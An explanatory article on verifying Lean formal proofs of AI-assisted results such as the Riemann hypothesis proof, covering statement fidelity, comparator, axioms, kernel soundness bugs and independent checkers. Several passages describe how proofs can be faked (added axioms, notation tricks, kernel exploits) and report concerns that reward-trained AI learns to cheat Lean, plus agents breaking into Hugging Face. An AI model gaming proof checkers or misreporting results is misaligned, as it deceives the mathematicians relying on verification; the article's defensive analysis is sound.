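*Formalization of Erdős problems* distinguishes formal proofs that completely resolve an Erdős problem from those that do not, such as work on problem 508, which asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance one have the same colour. A headline saying that AI had "formalized a result on problem 508" could describe either kind. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project has collected formal statements of many Erdős problems, generally without solutions. These statements deserve extra scrutiny because trying to prove a statement is a good way to find mistakes in it, and because AI systems may later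 be asked to prove or refute the statements as written.

### How much a person has to read

Checking the statement of a Lean proof can take only minutes. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document in which Sol claimed a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he was not reading AI-generated prose mathematics and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He needed less than five minutes to check that the code compiled, that its theorem stated that a counterexample exists, and that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib. He did not have to check the definition of a "Hopf algebra", for example, because Mathlib's reviewers had already done so.

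Checking a formal statement takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The start-up Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. These include the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the list's infinite families. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

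He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If Tau Ceti defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it. The argument does not work for definitions that are too broad. If a definition included groups that do not belong, the theorem would still be true, but weaker than the real classification. So a person should look hardest for definitions that are too broad.

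### Reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is at the easy end, because Mathlib already contained a definition of it. Here is an equivalent version, with the conditions in a different order and arrows between them:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line begins "for every s in ℂ", where ℂ is the set of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Three conditions on s follow, each with an arrow after it, and the conclusion comes last.

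`riemannZeta s = 0` says that s is a zero of the zeta function, a point at which the function's value is 0.

`¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). This excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis does not cover. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which also causes the problem in the Fermat example.

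The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function grows without limit and has no value. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives `riemannZeta` a placeholder value at 1. If the placeholder were 0, then 1 would count as a zero whose real part is not 1/2, and without the condition the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. The placeholder is actually about −0.98, so the condition makes no difference, but including it means the reader doesn't have to check that value.

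The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, means that the real part of s is 1/2. The full definition matches Riemann's conjecture that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2.

A sceptical reader could still ask whether `riemannZeta` is really the zeta function. Its definition in Mathlib is technical, but Mathlib also contains proofs that it equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so the reader can rely on those theorems and skip the definition.

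Alpöge did not write this definition, as Xataka points out, so he and Claude had no chance to adjust it to suit their proof.

### Comparator and the challenge file

A file can appear to prove the right theorem when Lean has checked a different one, or has not checked the proof at all. Lean lets users invent notation, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment team did so to make their formal theorem look as much as possible like Scholze's. Someone who wanted to cheat could use the same feature to make an easy theorem look like a famous one. Someone could also make an innocent mistake and leave the file containing the main theorem out of the build, which can then appear to succeed even though Lean never checked the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who claim a formal proof, tells them to make sure that the build compiles this file.

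Lean FRO's tool comparator guards against both problems. It starts from a "challenge" file, which somebody writes in a trusted environment and which contains the statement without the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis the file could be as short as this:

```
import Mathlib
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` marks a missing proof. Because the file imports only Mathlib, `RiemannHypothesis` must have Mathlib's definition, whatever the submission might define elsewhere. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, it checks that the exported proof proves the challenge statement. Lean FRO calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for situations like competitions with large rewards, where people have a reason to cheat.

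With comparator, a person only has to read the challenge file and trust Mathlib. Buzzard used it on Anthropic's 13.4 million lines about Fermat's last theorem. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent comparison tools to rule out an easier variant, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

People who use Comparator still have to read the challenge itself. OpenAI keeps the Lean code for its paper on Lech's conjecture in a folder of Comparator challenges, and the challenge there is Corollary 5.4, so a perfect match would show only that OpenAI had proved that corollary. If a statement needs 10,000 lines of new definitions, as the Hodge conjecture does for now, someone has to read those too.

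### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is partly about which statement it proved. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, contains four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them. Statements A and B say that a fluid which starts out moving smoothly, with no outside force acting on it, will move smoothly for ever. C and D say that smooth motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. (A and C are about a fluid that fills all of space, and B and D about one whose motion repeats periodically from place to place.)

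OpenAI set separate groups of AI agents to work on both sides of the question, and on 8 September it claimed to have proved C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

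To match the official statement, the formal one has to require the force to be smooth and the energy to stay finite. If the force did not have to be smooth, the theorem would be easy, because one could make the fluid infinitely fast by applying an infinite force. The formal statement also has to include the claim in statement C that, for some smooth starting motion and force, no smooth solution lasts for ever. This is stronger than the claim that one particular solution breaks down. To get from that weaker claim to statement C, one needs the known fact that two smooth, finite-energy solutions with the same starting motion and force must agree for as long as both exist.

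TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reported that there was no independent verdict on the day after the announcement. A reader of Computational Complexity asked how much confidence the Lean code justified. Another answered that a misstated theorem was a more likely problem than a bug in Lean, but that somebody had presumably checked the statement by then. Better evidence came in mid-October, when Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization wrote that there seemed to be little doubt that the solution was correct. They credited this to the Lean version, since they found the prose mostly incomprehensible.

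If the formal statement is faithful, the proof of C and D answers the problem as posed, because the official description explicitly allows a smooth outside force in both. Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Some doubted that proving C and D was enough. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted it had met the formal criteria, mainly because of the outside force. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the official description. The result does not settle A or B, and whether a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it is arguably the more natural question. OpenAI says that its agents found a breakdown without an outside force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

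Credit is also in dispute. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released results that he and Alpöge had obtained on related problems by following the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its own effort after learning of related work. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted it to start on 1 September, and says it later realised the rumour was about the two men. It contacted them once it had finished, offered to release the results together, and acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before publication. It considers it unlikely, but says it cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In October, Avigad and colleagues wrote that how OpenAI obtained the result and handled credit had angered mathematicians.

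Comparing the formal statement with Fefferman's description cannot settle that dispute, but Lean did affect how the rivals published. Buckmaster said Lean had verified the three results they released, and they were holding back another, on a variant of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, until its verification finished. Computational Complexity observed that mathematicians in both camps were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow.

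## Checking that a formal proof is valid

In late July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a formal proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker. But the proof was wrong because it exploited a bug in the kernel, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. Kumar was promoting his company, which uses a different checker, and anyone who reviewed his code could find the trick.

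Lean accepting a file once is not enough, so a careful check has five steps: compiling the source, listing the axioms the theorem depends on, exporting the raw proof, running the kernel on the export, and running independent checkers on the export.

### Compiling the source

Compiling catches honest mistakes, such as a missing case or a lemma that does not fit where the author used it. It is much weaker evidence against cheating, because a Lean source file can run its own commands while Lean processes it. Mathematicians rely on this feature for notation and tactics, but a dishonest author can misuse it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two specialists called Max and Thomas, describes how an author could replace the code that handles the word `theorem`, so that a line no longer means what it seems to mean. Importing a malicious file can be enough to run its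 commands, which might alter the reader's copy of Lean. Buzzard used a sandbox for this reason.

A bug outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that splits strings, and the company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

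### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists everything that the theorem takes for granted. For `and_flip`, the two-line theorem about "A and B", the list is empty. Most serious mathematics in Lean needs some or all of Mathlib's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: if two statements imply each other, they are equal, so a proof can replace one with the other.
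- `Quot.sound`: if an author decides to treat certain objects as the same, they become equal. On a clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour.
- `Classical.choice`: given a proof that a collection is not empty, one may pick an object from it, even without a rule for choosing one.

Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which most mathematicians assume without comment. Any other name on the list needs an explanation. Here are two ways to "prove" that 2 equals 3:

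```
axiom shortcut : 2 = 3
theorem cheat : 2 = 3 := shortcut
theorem unfinished : 2 = 3 := sorry
```

Lean compiles all three lines, with only a warning about the last. The word `axiom` makes Lean accept a statement without proof, so `cheat` follows validly from a false assumption. The axiom list for `cheat` contains `shortcut`, and the list for `unfinished` contains `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` uses. If an author leaves a `sorry` in a lemma, `sorryAx` appears in the list of every theorem that depends on that lemma, directly or indirectly.

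The list also shows whether a proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a claim by running compiled code. Anyone relying on such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler, which is much bigger than the kernel. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs on 1 August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reported that the main files contained no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`.

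An author can also write an assumption into the theorem's statement, as in the first Lean version of the unit distance disproof, and `#print axioms` will not list it. The command also runs in the same session as the untrusted source, which may have tampered with it, so it is safer to check the axioms again on the exported proof. The checker Nanoda lets its user specify which axioms to allow, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

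### Exporting the raw proof

Lean translates what an author writes into a much smaller language, the only one the kernel can process. A tool called lean4export saves the definitions, statements and proofs in that language as a plain data file. A checker then reads this file, which contains no commands for a computer to execute. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book, one purpose of this design is to let authors use all of Lean's conveniences without requiring people who check the result to trust any of them.

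Malicious source code might interfere with the export as it is being made, but this would achieve little, because the checkers examine the exported file itself. If that file contains a valid proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how the file was produced, and comparator will detect any change to the statement. The sandbox must still be secure, because code that escaped from it could corrupt the checking tools.

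### What the kernel does

Every object in Lean has a type. The type of 4 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the theorem's statement. A very short example is:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, is short for "reflexivity", the principle that anything equals itself. The kernel therefore has to check whether the two sides of 2 + 2 = 4 are the same thing.

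The kernel checks that 2 + 2 = 4 by applying the definition of addition, which has two rules: m + 0 is m, and m + (n + 1) is (m + n) + 1. The second rule turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1 and then ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1. The first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2, and adding 1 twice gives 4. Both sides are now 4, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would compare 4 with 5 and reject it.

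A long proof needs many of these small comparisons. Counting up in ones would take too long for large numbers, so the kernel can use ordinary computer arithmetic instead. This is faster but adds code that might contain a bug.

The kernel also has to check definitions, especially those of inductive types, which build objects out of simpler objects of the same kind. The natural numbers are an inductive type, since each is either 0 or one more than another natural number. A badly formed inductive type can lead to a contradiction, and a single contradiction is enough to prove anything. If 0 equalled 1, for example, multiplying both sides by any number would show that every number equals 0, so every equation between numbers would be true. A bug that lets somebody prove a contradiction is called a soundness bug.

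Kumar's was one of these. The kernel failed to check part of some complicated inductive definitions. Lean normally catches such errors before a definition reaches the kernel, but Kumar's code sent the definition to the kernel directly. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes de Moura's description of it as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were fine but the kernel did not enforce one of them.

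Six days before fixing Kumar's bug, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Hulin's bug worked only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so exporting the proof first was a complete defence. Kumar's bug survived export and worked even against comparator, according to Lean's notes on the second fix. A later list of kernel fixes from Lean FRO includes both kinds of bug and recommends external checkers such as nanoda against those that survive export.

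### Independent checkers

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++. Nanoda did not share the kernel bug that Kumar had found, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar built his proof to exploit both. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and the version that accepted the proof was only a week old.

Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a separate bug in each one. Adding checkers makes this harder, provided they are really different. Lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, derives directly from the official C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*.

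The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test that compares Lean proof checkers. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO announced it in January 2026. In the discussion thread he opened that day, *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a user asked about an invalid file that the checker nanoda had accepted. By late November the Arena ran 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. A checker may decline a test that uses features it does not support.

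| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / declined / accepted | Valid proofs: accepted / declined / rejected | Computing time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 34 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 2 / 0 | 16 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 0 / 7 | 40 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 3 / 0 | 144 / 6 / 0 | 17 min |
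| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 3 / 0 | 144 / 6 / 0 | 10 min |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 / 0 / 6 | 148 / 2 / 0 | crashed |

Accepting an invalid proof is a much more serious error than rejecting a valid one. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Six of those nine, written in five different languages, accepted the same one, so checkers written in different languages can still share mistakes. The official kernel and nanoda now reject all 97 invalid proofs. But the tests are public and developers can fix whatever their checkers fail, so a perfect score shows only that a checker avoids mistakes somebody has already thought of.

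Lean's developers also changed the logic itself. A project called the Kernel Logic Renovation is meant to make checkers easier to write. On 21 August, the developers issued a release that makes the kernel reject some unusual inductive definitions, which could previously go undetected in places the kernel did not check. They urged everyone on older versions to install it.

### How con-leche came about

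Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker, one proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean. In the summer of 2026 the theory behind that project was still unfinished, and Breitner looked for a quicker way. He describes this in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

Breitner began with a "verifying" checker, which justifies each of its steps as it goes along, in a simpler system that people already trust. A verified checker instead relies on a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. On 30 July he asked Claude to build a verifying checker by modifying nanoda, with set theory as the simpler system. The checker would interpret every Lean expression as a set. When it simplified 2 + 2 to 4, for example, it would also have to prove that the two expressions stood for the same set. When it decided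 that an object had a certain type, it would have to prove that the object's set was a member of the type's set.

After a few weeks the program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and Breitner gave up on it. The program had to carry long set-theoretic statements around, and it kept redoing checks that were needed to complete the justification but not to get the correct answer.

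The one piece worth keeping was code he had written to justify inductive types. It rebuilds the complicated ones from a few very basic types and proves, in Lean, that the rebuilt versions behave as they should. He released it as a separate tool on 17 August and thought it might help anyone writing a verified checker. He later wrote one himself, con-leche, and had only just finished it when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There is now a second verified checker, con-ron, written in Rust.

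The Lean and Mathlib communities say that a formal proof guarantees that neither program will ever accept a false proof, but only "relative to set theory". Breitner's earlier attempt suggests how such a proof can work. If each statement stands for the set of its proofs, then a false statement such as 2 + 2 = 5 stands for the empty set. Accepting a proof of it would mean accepting that the empty set has a member. So it is enough to show that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the corresponding claim about sets is true.

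Using more checkers would not protect against a contradiction in Lean's rules, because every checker that applied the rules correctly would accept proofs of false statements. A proof based on set theory rules out such a contradiction, as long as set theory is free of contradictions.

### Where the regress of trust ends

The guarantee for con-leche is itself a theorem whose proof needs checking. Con-leche is a Lean program, and the proof was almost certainly checked in Lean. One of the Arena's valid test files is a 669-megabyte export called "con-leche", presumably the program together with its correctness proof. The official kernel accepts the file in under four minutes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. Another 26 checkers, including nanoda and con-leche itself, also accept it, though a few take longer. One of them, kiota, was written from scratch rather than adapted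 from nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

Using Lean to verify a program that checks Lean proofs is somewhat circular. Con-leche's approval of its own correctness proof provides no evidence that the proof is valid, since a faulty checker might approve a faulty proof. Approval by the other checkers is stronger evidence. A false theorem could pass all the checkers only if con-leche had an error, bugs in the other checkers made them accept its correctness proof anyway, and the false theorem exploited con-leche's error while also passing the other checkers. Repeating the correctness proof in a proof assistant with a different logic would provide even stronger evidence.

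Nobody can remove the assumption about set theory. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A Lean proof that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction would show that Lean's logic is consistent, so it needs an assumption from outside that logic. Logicians know roughly how strong the assumption must be, because Lean's logic is about as strong as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, together with some "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and finding one would undermine prose proofs as much as formal ones.

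A person still has to read the formal statement of con-leche's guarantee and decide whether it means what it should, as with any other theorem. The guarantee is about con-leche's code, so one also has to trust the compiler that turns this code into a working program and the computer that runs it. Running several checkers on different machines is the best protection against faults in the compiler or computer, which is a good reason to keep using the unverified checkers.

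### The case against relying on Lean

Critics had predicted much of this. In January 2026, Dougherty and von Hippel (2026) warned in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* against treating proof assistants as a defence against AI systems that will take any shortcut to get a proof accepted. A system might add a convenient axiom without the user noticing. It might use a back door, such as a feature in the proof assistant ACL2 that tells the software to trust the user's code. This feature allows a "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3, and Lean has something similar. The system might also find a soundness bug, which would let it prove a contradiction. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, had recorded 83 such bugs, of which nine were still open.

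The complaint about axioms matters least for pure mathematics. Dougherty and von Hippel's example is `Classical.choice`, which can be a problem when a proof is supposed to yield a working program. Mathematicians use it all the time, though, and any stranger axiom would appear in the list of axioms the proof uses. Exporting the proof removes the back doors that depend on running code. Soundness bugs are the serious problem. One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses came from its developers' lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and that he knew of no holes in the kernel. By the end of July, Lean's developers had fixed two holes in it, but the progress since his reply suggests he was right that the weaknesses came from a lack of effort.

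Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" made to look as if one had. He is well placed to know about published proofs, but he would not necessarily hear about what happens while AI companies train their models. Max, one of the two people behind the wager, points out that OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to the Lean FRO, and that it is unclear whether its staff went looking for all of them or a model found some while trying to cheat.

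Max and Thomas have bet $256, for charity, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and they must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max is betting that it will happen, because companies increasingly train their models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards tend to learn to cheat. He also cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

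Thomas, who writes and reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he is betting against. Fakes tend to be fragile. The faulty definition in Kumar's proof, if typed as ordinary Lean source, would cause an error before it reached the kernel. A text search can often find the commands that could disguise such a definition, because they are distinctive. Experts can also load a suspicious export into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways without running any of the author's code. He worries more about size, because a small exploit is easy to spot in a short file, but AI systems can now surround one with 100 million lines of code.

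## How the Riemann hypothesis proof was checked, step by step

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, so an exploit could easily go unnoticed. Several people have put the proof through all five steps above, which makes it a good worked example.

The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. If this is true, the count of primes up to any given number stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

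### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with a Lean library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the library is more than seven times as long as Mathlib and that only one file contains comments.

The work took about six weeks. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge says the discovery came late on 15 November. Mint (2026) reports that he then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list on the stock market.

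He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there are at most ten solutions. Stepanov showed that a root repeats by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate whole numbers.

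Alpöge says he thought of combining two techniques that worked in a toy version of the problem, and that he found the right setting for trying them on the real one. The substitute for repeated roots was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that there were tens of such moments.

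He also wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

According to the note, there was no prose proof because it would be too long, with a machine-written draft running to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November Alpöge apologised in a post and said that this number was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he released only the Lean code because he did not want a "slop writeup" attached to the problem and did not think he could write anything readable himself. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but that number seems to come from another of Alpöge's jokes,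 about work on Yang–Mills theory, which he explained in the same post. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Some readers took this as an admission that the proof was faulty, but he replied that he was not questioning the proof, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*.

### The first day of checking

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of the results of his checks by the evening of the release. Hindustan Times wrote that day that checking the proof could take weeks. The table shows the state of his checks at 22:05 UTC on 20 November. A module is one file of the library, and a thread is one of the streams of work a computer runs in parallel.

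| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) | Run time, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 | – |
| Run every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | about 18:17 | – |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted | 19:05 | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche (newest version), on the exported proof | Accepted | 21:19 | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing the theorems with the challenge file | All five match | 21:19 | – |
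| lean4lean, module by module | All accepted, five on a second run | about 21:55 | – |
| con-leche and con-ron (older versions supplied with Lean) | Declined | – | – |
| Lean's kernel, on the exported proof | No verdict yet | still running | – |
| comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed; kernels unfinished | still running | – |

Sutherland found that all five theorems in the main file depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. This matters because someone could change what `RiemannHypothesis` means by altering Mathlib, without changing the proof.

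The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. The export of the challenge file takes up only 0.35 gigabytes.

**The five timeouts.** In five modules, the proof relies on the kernel to verify a claim by direct calculation. Lean4lean stops a calculation after a set number of steps, and the default limit was too low for these five modules. Sutherland raised the limit and all five passed. A timeout is not evidence against a proof, because the checker stops before the calculation is finished.

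The older versions of con-leche and con-ron did not support one of the inductive types in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. The newer con-leche supports that type and accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the export. The version of lean4lean supplied with the same release of Lean could not read the files because Alpöge had used an earlier release.

Con-leche comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and Sutherland ran it in its "verified" mode. As long as that proof covers the newer version, adding support for another type cannot have made con-leche accept a false theorem, even if the programmer made the change to get the Riemann hypothesis proof through.

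At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, less than 16 hours after Sutherland's update, the Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement certifying that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. On Sutherland's machines, the kernel had accepted every module directly, but it and comparator were still checking the export on 22 November, according to iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Someone else's run may have finished sooner, or the statement may count the direct check of the modules as a check of the export. The discrepancy is minor either way, because nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the whole export.

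Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The proof would also have to trigger those bugs, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two checkers only because he designed it to do so.

### What the checks cover

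The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis itself. Sutherland's checks also cover the other four theorems, which include the same claim for all Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes divide among different remainders. One of them is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, with those that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11.

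People still had to read the five statements. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from an earlier project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an explanation of why the Lean code for all five statements means what it should. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a good test because a subtly wrong definition would probably make some of those proofs fail.

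Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis covers only Dirichlet L-functions, though some mathematicians use the name for a much larger family that includes the L-functions of elliptic curves. He expects the method to extend to the zeta functions of number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. On 29 November Axiom Math announced such an extension for two kinds of number field. Its Lean code assumes three outside theorems as axioms. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* explains that someone still has to check that the axioms match the published theorems. Until then the result is conditional, like the first Lean version of the unit distance disproof.

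Checking a proof also does not show who found it. The only account of Claude's contribution comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. He has been frank that little of the later work was his, but readers have already taken one of the note's jokes literally, so its other details call for some caution. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders cannot easily test how much the model can do without him.

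### Claude's part in the checking

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run commands on a user's computer. Rubinstein used it too, for separate checks in Waterloo that he finished on 21 November. Claude had also helped to find the proof, and the two mathematicians checked it in the week Claude's maker went public.

This would be a serious problem if Claude had judged the proof, but it only started the checkers and recorded the results. As Hindustan Times points out, Lean's checker is a different kind of software from an AI model and follows its rules literally. Claude could still have run a checker on the wrong file, left out an important setting, or reported a success that never happened.

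Other people can catch mistakes like these. Sutherland published his logs, the exported proof and a "hash" of each file, which is a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The hash of his challenge file matches the one from a separate project. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the export and run the checkers by hand. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on Sutherland's 64 threads. A project called rh-trim has also run the proof through checkers written in C# and Java, and both accepted it.

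Sutherland's use of Claude Code therefore matters very little here, though it would matter if his page were the only evidence. It is also a reason not to count his checks and Rubinstein's as fully independent, since Claude could have made the same mistake in both.

### The proof in 76,000 lines

Rh-trim's volunteers set out to map the proof and shrink it. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code, and that the rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. They then tried to delete everything the final theorems did not use, which would have removed only about 8 percent of the code, but the trimmed version never compiled.

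On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. He had produced it with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which is less than half a percent of the original and shorter than Gauss's code for sphere packing in 24 dimensions. A more readable edition, with guides, has about 300,000 lines.

Sernau says he expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then put the simplified proof back into compact form. This let him remove detours across many files that a search for unused code would have missed. Some parts needed new arguments. Alpöge had guessed that most of his code was unnecessary, and the rewrite confirmed it.

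The short version is also much easier to check. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to IT之家, while an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib can build the short version in an hour or two. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that comparator took five hours to confirm that the short version proves exactly the five challenge statements. Two versions of Lean's kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland ran the same check inside the sandbox on two machines and got the same result.

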